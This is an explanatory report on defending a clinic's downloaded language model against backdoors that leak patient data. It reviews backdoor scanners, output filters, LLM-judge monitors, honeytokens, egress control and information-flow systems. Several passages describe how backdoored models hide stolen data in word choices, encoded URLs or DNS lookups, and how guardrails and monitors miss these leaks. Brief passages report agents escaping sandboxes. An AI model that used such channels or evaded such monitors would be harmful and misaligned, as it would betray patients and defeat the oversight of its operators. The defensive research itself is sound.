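| Method | What the tester needs | Parameters | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | The weights | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Sun and colleagues | Output probabilities of the suspect and its base; a list of tasks | 8 billion | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
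| Hughes and colleagues, candidate list | The weights, the hidden behaviour and a list containing the trigger | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 | No overall rate |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and about five clean versions | Under 500 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

None of these tests used a backdoor that steals private data. The clinic could run Microsoft's method on its downloaded model, and would have good reason to reject the model if the method flagged it. A clean result would mainly rule out a memorised trigger phrase with an obvious effect.

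Even better scanners may miss some backdoors. Khilar summarises proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can detect. In those proofs the attacker constructs the weights directly, so the results may not apply to backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

### Whether the clinic's own fine-tuning removes a backdoor

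The clinic retrains its model on its old letters anyway, and this might erase hidden behaviour, depending on how the backdoor was made. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tests the case of a user who downloads a backdoored image model that recognises German traffic signs and fine-tunes it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. One pass through the new data erased a backdoor made by editing the weights by hand. A backdoor trained in with poisoned examples faded slowly. A third, built into the network's design, still worked after many passes because fine-tuning does not change the design.

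The results for language models are just as mixed. Clean fine-tuning removed TrojanStego's hidden messages and weakened the length-triggered leak, but barely affected the agents trained by Boisvert and colleagues. The extraction backdoor leaked more as fine-tuning went on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a specialised method that trains the model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed. This improved removal without requiring the defender to know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

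Fine-tuning can switch on a backdoor. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), the attacker plants a backdoor and then adjusts the last layers of the network to suppress it. When the user fine-tunes the model, those layers change and the backdoor returns. The method relies on batch normalisation, a way of rescaling signals that is common in image models but not in current language models. However, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning activates a backdoor in a language model.

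*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on image classifiers that also takes effect only after the customer adapts the model, here through visual prompt learning instead of fine-tuning. The customer leaves the weights alone and learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border around each picture, that makes the model perform a new task. The backdoor acts only when a picture has both a learned border and the attacker's trigger.

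The attacker does not know which border the customer will learn, so they repeatedly learn one of their own and train the model to misclassify triggered pictures that have it. In one test, BadBone worked on 98.66% of triggered pictures. Six existing defences were largely ineffective against it. The attack causes wrong classifications but does not leak data, and the researchers did not test it on language models.

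Because of these attacks, the clinic should test its model again after fine-tuning it. A test of the downloaded version could miss a backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning. Running contextual privacy tests on both versions would also show whether training on the clinic's own letters had made the model more likely to disclose private information. Results from scanners that compare a model's weights with those of the base model are easier to interpret for the downloaded version, because the clinic's training also changes the weights.

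### What official guidance asks for

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team attack a model before it goes into a critical system. They also recommend checking where models and data come from, filtering at runtime and monitoring for unusual behaviour, because no single safeguard is enough.

The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of security risks, advises buyers to vet suppliers, keep an inventory of components, check signatures and file hashes, and test a model on the tasks they plan to use it for. It also warns that suppliers can fine-tune a model to get around published benchmarks. The voluntary Generative AI Profile from NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to assess their suppliers, keep monitoring third-party systems and plan for those systems to fail.

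Article 15 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Components released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The clinic could ask a company for such an agreement even if its own system is not high-risk, but a supplier known only by a username is unlikely to sign one.

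## Filtering what the model sends out

A model that passes every check before deployment can still leak private data, so the clinic also needs to monitor the model while it runs. A filter is software that reads data passing between parts of the system, then lets it through, blocks it or raises an alarm. It only has to detect a leak as it happens, so it can work without finding the backdoor's trigger.

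### Where a filter can sit

The clinic can filter three channels, each with different leaks: the text that people will read, the arguments of tool calls (the search terms, addresses and file contents that the model fills in), and the results that tools return to the model.

| What the filter reads | Leaks it can catch | Leaks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text for people | Openly copied records, memorised identifiers, careless remarks | Anything sent by tool call; data hidden in the choice of words |
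| Tool-call arguments | Uploads and web requests that carry private data | Data in letters; data that a command collects only when it runs |
| Retrieved material | Instructions planted in web pages; replies that steer the conversation | Data the model has already sent |

Models without malicious training can also leak private data through the arguments they pass to tools. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a real agent whose user asked it to email a payment date to an auditor. The tool that read the transaction log returned the full record, and the agent emailed all of it, including the card number and security code. A filter on the agent's reply to the user would have missed the leak, because the data was in the email.

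The filter has to cover every argument of every tool. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's tool calls for signs that someone has hijacked the agent. One of the few attacks that got past it put stolen credentials in a password-change field, which the system did not check.

### Matching patterns

The simplest filter looks for text in a known format, such as an email address, which contains an @ sign, or a payment card number, which has 12 to 19 digits. It can also search for exact values that the clinic wants to protect, such as its own passwords. Pattern matching is fast, runs on the clinic's own server, and lets staff see which rule triggered an alert.

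A rule-based filter recognises only the forms that its rules describe. In Rassul and Rashid's tests, one model sometimes added spaces to bank account numbers, which broke exact matching. Rewording is harder to catch, because a letter that mentions "the headteacher we treated for alcoholism" may identify a patient without containing a name or number.

Encoding also defeats plain matching. The Back-Reveal attack encodes stolen notes in a web address, so a search for patients' names finds nothing. The clinic's filter could undo common encodings before it searches, and flag any long unreadable string in a web request. Zhang and Pei recommend flagging such strings, along with any argument that the model took from its memory store, but they did not test either measure.

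Pattern-based tools can miss most personal data even when nobody has deliberately disguised it. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 invented documents in 25 languages. Microsoft's Presidio, which combines patterns with software that recognises names, found 23% of details written out in full and 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith". It found only 7% of the most sensitive details, which include health information and dates of birth. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77% of those sensitive details.

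The test was hard for Presidio because it covered 51 kinds of information. A clinic that writes in English and looks only for phone numbers and email addresses would probably get better results, but a diagnosis has no fixed format for a filter to match.

### Trained detectors

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. It scores each text and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold the deployer chooses. A lower threshold catches more leaks but causes more false alarms.

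In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on text written by language models. They gave six models invented personal details, asked for the details back, and checked whether each filter detected them when a model repeated them. The table shows averages over the six models. The risk-weighted score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed leaks and false alarms. It gives card and social security numbers nine times the weight of names and job titles.

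| Filter | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Simple classifier based on word counts | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and identifiers | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini, asked to judge each text | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus, asked to judge each text | 85% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most dangerous ones. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that the long reasoning rewords the private details. A clinic therefore can't rely on a filter's published score and has to test it on text from the clinic's own model.

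Private data can also appear in the model's reasoning. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, the average leak rate rose from 52.3% to 86.3%. If the clinic's software displays or logs this reasoning, filtering only the finished letter is not enough.

These tests counted only details that a model repeated directly, so the filters would probably miss more in practice, where a model can also paraphrase.

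### Judging whether a call fits the request

A detector for personal data can't determine whether a tool call is legitimate. The clinic's model has to send a patient's name and diagnosis to the hospital when a doctor asks for a referral, but should not send them anywhere when the doctor asks about side effects. Boisvert and colleagues argue that an action alone rarely shows whether it is malicious, and that a defence has to account for the user's goal and the earlier steps.

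A second language model can make this judgement. It reads the conversation and the proposed call, then decides whether the request justifies the call. Since this is slow, Pallakonda and colleagues put a faster check in front of it in the monitor they built to catch SilentCall's hidden uploads:

1. A classifier with 66 million parameters reads each call without the conversation and labels it safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
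2. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether to block the call. All other calls go ahead.

They tested the monitor on 10,007 calls that run commands. The last column of the table applies each false-positive rate to 9,999 legitimate calls.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False-positive rate | Average delay per call | False alarms in 9,999 legitimate calls |
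|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms | 1,635 |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms | 173 |
| With Qwen3.5-2B, also judging warnings | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms | 445 |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms | 73 |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms | 67 |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the second configuration, which catches every malicious call with a model small enough to run locally.

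The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because it is based on a single malicious upload. Of the 10,007 calls in the test, 3,181 were copies of that upload and 6,826 were legitimate calls with thousands of different commands. The test shows that the monitor recognises this upload in many different conversations. It is encouraging that the classifier had not seen the upload during training, but the test does not show whether the monitor would recognise other methods of stealing data. The false-positive rate is based on much more varied evidence, but all of it comes from software work, so a clinic's rate could be higher or lower.

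Adjusting the classifier's threshold could not replace the judge. At a threshold of 0.99, the classifier still caught every upload and its false-positive rate fell to 5.0%. At 0.999, it caught none, because every copy of the upload had the same score of about 0.997. One legitimate call scored higher, so any threshold that caught the uploads would also flag that call.

The smallest judge also wrongly let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations the user was asking about passwords for cloud storage, so a command that handled such passwords seemed relevant. In one case, the judge's explanation was that the call involved no credentials or outside addresses, although it involved both. Accuracy also depends on how the judge's answers are chosen. In an earlier test that sampled them at random instead of taking the most likely ones, detection was lower, at 73%, and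 the false-positive rate was higher, at 29%.

Other systems that check an agent's actions against its task raise more false alarms. According to Rassul and Rashid, TaskShield lets only 2.07% of attacks through but blocks about 30% of legitimate requests. MELON, which runs the agent a second time with key data hidden and compares its actions across the two runs, has a false-alarm rate of 9.28%.

### One bad call among 10,000

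A false-positive rate of 1.73% sounds low, but almost all of an agent's calls are legitimate. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls a day and one is malicious. The recommended monitor catches the malicious call and also flags about 173 of the 9,999 others. In general, if b is the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

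P(malicious | alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

With b = 0.0001, d = 1 and f = 0.0173, about 0.6% of alarms are real, or one in 174. At two minutes per alarm, checking them would take nearly six hours a day. People who see that many false alarms tend to start approving everything.

If the monitor blocks calls automatically, false alarms interrupt work instead. A task that needs five calls would fail about 8% of the time if the errors were independent.

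The clinic is better off because it makes fewer calls. With 300 requests a day and four calls per request, it would get about 21 false alarms a day. It could also group the alarms by destination. SilentCall would produce about 300 alarms a day for the same outside address, which would stand out among 21 unrelated ones. A backdoor that acts once a month would not stand out, so the clinic would have to examine every alarm to find it.

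The monitor's average delay of 520 milliseconds comes from a test in which almost a third of the calls were malicious and 42.9% went to the judge. In normal use, only about 16% would go to the judge, so the average delay should be closer to 200 milliseconds.

### Why ready-made guardrails missed the leaks

Guardrails are ready-made filters for language models. Two studies report that they failed against backdoored agents, for different reasons.

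Zhang and Pei tested NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard against Back-Reveal. Both products inspected the text that came back from the attacker's server, after the stolen notes had already left. Neither inspected outgoing requests, so the experiment measured whether the attacker's reply could reach the model and steer the conversation, not whether the guardrails could stop the theft.

In the test, search software ranked the attacker's reply against other documents and kept the top five results. The guardrails then checked those five. The percentages below are the shares of the attacker's replies that reached the model.

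| Attacker's reply | Ranking only | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Open instructions added | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Steering worded as information | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

Of the replies that survived the ranking, NeMo Guardrails removed about 39% of those with open instructions but only 2% of the disguised ones. LLM Guard removed about 59% and 8%. Both filters are designed to find suspicious instructions, and a reply that contains only accurate drug information has none. These results don't show how the same products would perform on outgoing requests, and they may be hard to reproduce because the paper gives two different version numbers for each product.

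Boisvert and colleagues report that four guardrail models failed when they screened the training data for poisoned agents, which is a supplier's job. The guardrails did not monitor the finished agent. On directly poisoned data, none of them found more than 8% of the malicious examples. One, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, wrongly flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers. A filter that treats all personal data as suspicious would cause the same problem at a clinic, where nearly everything the model handles is personal.

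AprielGuard did better when the malicious examples contained visible hidden instructions. It found 69.3% of those in the web data with no false alarms, but more than 370 malicious examples remained in the dataset.

Two guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, ran alongside the finished agents. They checked what each agent read and did, and ended the task if they found a problem. The customer-service agents still leaked data in every triggered task, and the web agents in about 85% to 95% of theirs. The filters were in a suitable place, but the researchers had set them to detect jailbreaks, unethical or harmful content, insecure code and hidden characters. No setting covered private data going to an unfamiliar address, and a polite, correctly formatted request containing a customer's details fits none of those categories.

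A filter can also fail because its examples of normal behaviour are unrepresentative. Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, which monitors a model's internal activity and flags anything unlike what it recorded on clean data. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the clean data differed from the test tasks.

Filters for retrieved material vary just as widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors of planted instructions on harmless tool results. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool results in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. On the first benchmark, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another, Horizon-Labs, flagged none in the first benchmark and 0.7% in the second. The clinic should measure false alarms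 on results from its own records system before it buys a filter.

### Filters that send private data outside

The best filters in these tests were often hosted models. If the clinic used Claude Opus to check its letters for leaks, it would send every letter to an outside company, including those without leaks.

The same is true of SilentCall's monitor, whose judge reads the whole conversation before the proposed call. In the clinic's case, that may include a patient's record. Replacing the local Qwen3.5-2B judge with the hosted gpt-5-nano would avoid about 106 false alarms per 10,000 calls, but the organisation would send about 1,635 conversations a day to OpenAI, nearly all of them harmless. Pallakonda and colleagues count it as an advantage that the local judge needs no external service, but they did not measure how much private data a hosted judge would receive.

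For most clinics, the extra false alarms would be the smaller problem. GLiNER2 has only 205 million parameters and can also run locally. Another option is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the open-weight model that attackers imitated on Hugging Face in May 2026. Vats and colleagues tested it on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed details and false alarms. It scored 0.51, compared with 0.20 for Presidio and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Privacy Filter also comes from an outside supplier, so the clinic should confirm that it has the real model.

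A local filter can also leak private data. While developing their judge, Ahrend and colleagues found that it sometimes gave long answers that could repeat the private data it was checking. They solved this by forbidding it to repeat the data and requiring a fixed answer format. The filter's log needs protection too, because it records every blocked message, and those messages contain the clinic's most sensitive text.

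### Rewriting the text

These detectors are unlikely to catch data hidden in the choice of words, because the letter contains nothing that looks private. The clinic could instead have a second model paraphrase each letter before it leaves. The second model's word choices do not follow the hidden code, so they overwrite the message.

If half of the 32 tokens that carry a 32-bit secret were replaced, the secret would survive in only about one in 65,000 letters (2¹⁶), even if the other tokens stayed in place. The defence assumes that the second model comes from a different supplier and that the secret is encoded in the wording. A faithful paraphrase keeps the facts, so it would not remove private information that the letter states openly.

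Paraphrasing with a second model would undo part of the fine-tuning, so the letters would lose some of the clinic's style, and they might also become less accurate. Inaccuracy is the more serious risk, because the second model could change "may have had a reaction" to "had a reaction", or leave out a dose. Paraphrasing lost details in the RAGLeak experiments, and a patient's letter could lose them in the same way. The clinic could make the second model leave names, doses and dates unchanged, and have the doctor read the letter after the paraphrase, but it would still have to measure the error rate on its own letters.

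Paraphrasing does not help with output that cannot be reworded, such as the lists of random numbers from which Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered PINs. Filtering also did little to protect the PINs. In the easier test with four PINs, the attacker was right 77.2% of the time without a filter and more than 73% of the time with one.

Adding random noise to the model's choice of digits worked better. In a small test, the attacker recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with stronger noise. Moderate noise made the model about 6% worse, and stronger noise about 24% worse, by a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. The comparison is rough because the versions with and without noise stored their weights at different precision.

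### Planted credentials as an alarm

The clinic can also plant false information where a thief would take it, then check outgoing messages for it. Security specialists call this information a honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026), which summarises the history of the technique, lists fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials as examples. No legitimate task requires a fake password, so finding one in an outgoing message is strong evidence of a leak, which largely avoids the base-rate problem.

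Rassul and Rashid planted five fake items for an agent to find, including an access key, an administrator's password and a database address. They combined these with fake tools that no legitimate task would need and a list of approved values for tool arguments. The system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.8%.

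The fake credentials contributed little to that result. Rassul and Rashid explain that these credentials never raised an alarm in the standard tests, because the agents did not open the files containing them. They did raise alarms in separate attacks aimed at stealing credentials. The paper is inconsistent about this, since it also says that only the fake credentials raised alarms on Llama 3.3, while its results table lists 105 alarms from the check on approved values. All the attacks were prompt injections, so the study does not show how the traps would work against a model with a backdoor.

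A fake password placed among the environment settings could help detect SilentCall, depending on where the alarm checks for it. The password would be uploaded with the other settings, but a filter that searches tool arguments would miss it because the upload command reads the settings only when it runs.

The clinic can also create an account that nobody uses and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with its password. This alarm works no matter how the data left or how the attacker encoded it, so it also covers passwords hidden in the wording of a letter. However, it goes off only after the theft, and only if the attacker tries the password.

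The clinic could protect its memory store in a similar way, by adding a note about an invented patient whose email address the clinic monitors. Back-Reveal takes whatever the store returns, so the invented patient's details could leave with the real ones. If a message arrived at that address, the clinic would know that somebody had its data. The note would need a label visible to staff so that no doctor acts on it.

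Fake credentials are more useful if the model never sees the real ones. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials, and the model's context contains only fakes. A model that leaks its context then reveals no real credentials and sets off the alarm. However, the paper explicitly excludes malicious model suppliers and credentials that leave in tool-call arguments, so its tests do not cover the clinic's main worries.

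## Keeping private data and network access apart

A filter has to recognise private data on its way out. The clinic can rely less on filters by limiting the model's access to data or to the network. A model that cannot reach a secret, or cannot send anything to an outsider, cannot leak the secret, however it was trained. Either restriction removes one of the four conditions for a leak, so it works against backdoors, prompt injections and accidental leaks.

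*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Software outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every request for a file, a command or a network connection. The argument is meant to hold even if the weights contain a backdoor. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that in each one, data flowed somewhere the system should have blocked.

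The protection depends on the software that enforces it. According to the same paper, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment through infrastructure that the environment shared with other systems.

### Giving the model less data

The clinic's model can look up any patient, so a backdoored version could copy thousands of records while it writes one letter. The clinic can prevent this by removing the lookup tool and having its own software supply the record. When a doctor opens a patient's file and asks for a letter, the software passes only that record to the model. The model might still leak it, but cannot reach anyone else's. At 300 requests a day, the model would take more than a month to receive 10,000 patients' records, even if every request concerned a different patient.

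The software can also select fields by the type of letter. A sick-leave letter needs a name and some dates, while a letter to an anaesthetist needs medication and allergies. The software may leave out something important, such as an old reaction to a drug that nobody recorded as an allergy. Doctors would need an easy way to add missing facts, and somebody would have to maintain the lists of fields.

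### Replacing identifiers

Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with codes before the model reads the text. The clinic's software could turn "Anna Weber, born 4 March 1961" into "[PATIENT], born [DATE]" and keep the real values in a table that the model cannot reach. The model writes the letter with the codes, and the software restores the real values when the letter is finished. The software must not restore them in tool calls, or a web search that mentions "[PATIENT]" would reveal her name.

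The codes should be random. Some systems instead hash the original value, but a thief with a hashed date of birth can recover the date by hashing every date in the past century (about 36,500) and finding the match. Using new codes for each request also makes it harder to link letters about the same patient.

Replacement works best for details that the records system keeps in separate fields, because the software can search for their exact values. It needs a detector to find other names, such as that of a daughter mentioned in a doctor's notes, and the earlier tests showed how much detectors can miss. The diagnosis usually has to stay, and a rare one can identify a patient in a small town. The coded text also remains personal data for the clinic under EU law, because the clinic holds the table that reverses the codes.

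The letters may get slightly worse. Without the patient's sex, the model may choose the wrong pronoun, and without an age it may miss that a dose is unusual. The software can supply both as separate facts, but this makes the patient a little easier to identify.

### Keeping passwords away from the model

SilentCall finds passwords in the server's environment settings, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment. The clinic can do this with a credential broker, a separate program that holds the password to the records system. The clinic's software sends its request for a record to the broker, which adds the password. If the broker runs on another machine or under a protected account, no command the model writes can read the password.

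For tools that need their own credential, the broker can issue one that gives access to a single service and expires after a few minutes. *Model-as-a-Trojan* recommends such credentials over permanent ones, though it did not test either measure. A short lifetime is a weak defence against automated theft, because a program can use the credential within seconds. It helps more if the records system also blocks connections from outside the clinic's network.

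The broker has to enforce the limits on lookups as well as hide the password. If it returns any patient's record on request, the model can read them all without the password.

### Limiting where data can go

Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. The safest version blocks everything except a short list of approved destinations. It has to run where the model's commands cannot change it, such as on a separate firewall.

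Approving commands is more error-prone than approving destinations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran one such command without asking. By hiding instructions in a code file, an attacker got the agent to send out access keys with that command.

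An approved destination is safe only if an attacker cannot read what arrives there. A site where anyone can open an account and receive files is a poor choice, even if its owner is reputable. Installed tools also count as destinations. Jia and colleagues showed that an agent can pass its context to a malicious tool as ordinary input.

Even a trustworthy site receives whatever the model types into its search box. To avoid this, the clinic can have the model pick a drug from a fixed list and let ordinary software build the web address. A choice among 2,000 drugs conveys at most about 11 bits (log₂ 2,000), and normally only the site's owner can see it. If the clinic keeps a copy of the guidance on its own server, the model's choice doesn't reach the site at all, but a copy updated weekly may be up to a week out of date.

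A system that blocks web traffic can still leak data if it can look up the addresses of websites. In 2026, *Model-as-a-Trojan* got a secret out of a sandbox that allowed only these domain-name lookups. When the researchers restricted lookups to approved names, the model still tried to send the secret, but nothing got out. The refused lookups appeared in a log, so anyone monitoring the log could detect the attempt.

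The researchers tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, but the restriction does not depend on how the model works. They also report that an OpenAI research agent found this route out of a sandbox, although nobody had trained it to leak anything, and that OpenAI then introduced approved lists for lookups.

### Separating private memory from the network

The Back-Reveal attack needs a model that can both read stored notes and contact outside servers. The clinic can split these abilities between a records session, which reads patient data and has no network connection, and a web session, which can search the internet but never receives patient data. Both sessions can use the same model, even a backdoored one, because neither can complete the leak. *Model-as-a-Trojan* suggests a similar split, in which the copy of the model that uses tools does not hold the conversation.

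The two sessions need separate memory stores and folders, because the records session could leave data in a shared one for the web session to send. Search queries also need to come from outside the records session, so a doctor who wants to know the usual dose for an adult with kidney disease has to type that question into the web session. This takes time, and the doctor may include a patient's name out of habit.

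Moving text from the session with network access to the records session is safer than the reverse. Text from a malicious web page might mislead the model in the records session and introduce errors into a letter, but it cannot give that session a network connection.

### Labels that follow the data

Some tasks require both private data and network access. For example, an agent emailing a referral has to send part of a patient's record to a hospital. Information-flow control allows such transfers if they follow set rules. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, applies the same labels to anything the model produces from it, and checks the labels against those rules before each action.

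Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. If the model writes a letter after reading a record and a note, the letter's readers are those who may read both:

readers(letter) = readers(record) ∩ readers(note)

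Suppose the clinic and the hospital may both read Anna Weber's record, but only the clinic may read a note about another patient. If the model writes a letter with both documents in its context, only the clinic may read the letter, so the software refuses to send it to the hospital. It refuses even if the letter never mentions the other patient, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the model.

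These labels can soon stop an agent from working, because everything the model does after reading one untrusted web page counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores restricted data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or send a narrow question about it to an isolated second model. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so the rules can treat it as less dangerous than free text.

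CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also introduced in 2025, keeps the two roles further apart. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text.
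4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this before every tool call.

A web page cannot change the program, because the planning model never sees the page. But as *SPA* (2026) points out, a fixed plan does not control where the data goes. *SPA* also keeps its controls on data that an agent stores and reuses in a later request, which matters for a memory store like the clinic's. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES, previously only a research system, in the company's Agent Framework in May 2026.

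### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o and no attack, an unprotected agent completed 70% to 99% of tasks, depending on the type of work, while FIDES completed 41% to 59% with its rules switched on. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that no attack had succeeded against FIDES.

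Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing system, found a much larger loss in its own tests of CaMeL and FIDES. Those tests used AgentDojo and a new benchmark, ReplanInject, whose 45 tasks require the agent to read outside text, usually to find out what to do next. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4.1, then with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

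| System | AgentDojo, no attack | ReplanInject, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5%, 86.6% | 20.2%, 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 42.3%, 46.4% | 9.8%, 8.8% |
| FIDES | 25.8%, 38.1% | 5.1%, 3.3% |
| FIDES, with a user who approves blocked actions | 50.5%, 84.5% | 36.6%, 75.2% |
| Trident, with a user who approves blocked actions | 68.0%, 79.4% | 54.2%, 64.4% |

ReplanInject favours Trident, which lets an agent revise its plan after it reads something. CaMeL has to write its program before it reads anything, so it can hardly do tasks like "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL's rules blocked a legitimate action because the action depended on untrusted text. Trident's flexibility makes it more expensive to run. With GPT-4.1, an AgentDojo task cost about 12 cents, compared with about 1 cent for the unprotected agent.

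Security also depends on which blocked actions the user approves. On ReplanInject, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded against Trident when the user approved everything, and none did when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo from earlier systems. They consider the usual comparison unfair because the tests let the unprotected agent act freely, whereas real agents already ask a person to approve risky actions. The researchers therefore also count approvals. Their system, Prudentia, gives the planning model the rules so that it can take them into account, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. For example, it can ask a user to vouch once for an email that lists ten jobs instead of approving each job separately.

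More recent models seem to lose less performance when their actions are restricted. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that blocks an action but offers the agent a permitted way to proceed, such as getting approval for that one call. With three 2026 models, the system completed 88% to 90% of tasks in simulated company workflows. Versions with permissive rules completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across two benchmarks. However, the researchers designed the company workflows themselves, and the runs repeated only 44 different tasks.

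These systems suit the clinic's letters because a referral takes the same steps whatever the record contains: get the record, find the hospital's address, write the letter. An agent that read the clinic's inbox and dealt with each message would lose much more usefulness, because its actions would depend on the contents of the messages. On tasks where the choice of actions depended on outside text, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of runs under attack.

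### If the planning model is compromised

All of these experiments used models without backdoors and put the attack in something the agent reads. Costa and colleagues explicitly trust the language model, and Kolluri and colleagues trust the planning model. A clinic that doubts its supplier cannot trust the model in this way, and some of the rules do not work without that trust.

FIDES has two main rules. The trusted-action rule allows a tool call if the decision to make it was based only on trusted data. The permitted-flow rule allows data to go only to people who may read it. Suppose a doctor asks about a drug's side effects, and a backdoored planning model calls a tool to send the patient's notes to the attacker. The doctor's question and the clinic's notes are both trusted, so the call satisfies the trusted-action rule, even though the decision came from the backdoor. But the call breaks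 the permitted-flow rule, because the attacker is not allowed to read the notes.

Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if the call satisfies either rule. That makes sense when the planning model can be trusted, since the user may want to share something, but it would let this leak through. To stop it, the clinic would have to apply the permitted-flow rule to every outgoing call.

*Trident* proves that every action must pass a policy that an administrator wrote beforehand, whatever the models do, so this limit would hold even with a backdoored planning model. Such a model might get around another safeguard, though. Trident normally asks the user about an action that goes beyond the current task, but not if all the action's inputs are trusted, and an address that the planning model invented without reading any outside text would apparently count as trusted. According to the paper, its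 guarantee covers the integrity of the agent's actions, not confidentiality.

Kravchenko and colleagues make the weakest assumptions about the model, allowing it to propose any action. They prove that even a hostile model cannot send data to an unauthorised recipient unless someone with the power to approve that call does so. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, the tool descriptions are accurate and the enforcement software has no errors.

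It also excludes covert channels, in which a model signals through actions the rules permit. For example, a model could reveal a fact by choosing which of two approved pages to open, if the attacker can see the choice. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude information an observer can infer from the order or timing of tool calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies further gaps in CaMeL's tracking.

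The details of refused requests may also reveal private data. In a formal model of an agent with CaMeL-style labels, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that no private data gets out, however the second model behaves, as long as outsiders cannot see those details. The clinic should therefore not send full error logs to its supplier for technical support, though showing only which tool the system refused is harmless.

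Labels also cover only the data that software gives to the model. If the model memorised an old patient's diagnosis during the clinic's fine-tuning, that diagnosis has no label, and the rules would let the model include it in a letter about someone else.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data from whoever operates the machine. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside protected hardware, so an administrator at a cloud company cannot simply read the records. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, which the clinic can check before it releases any data.

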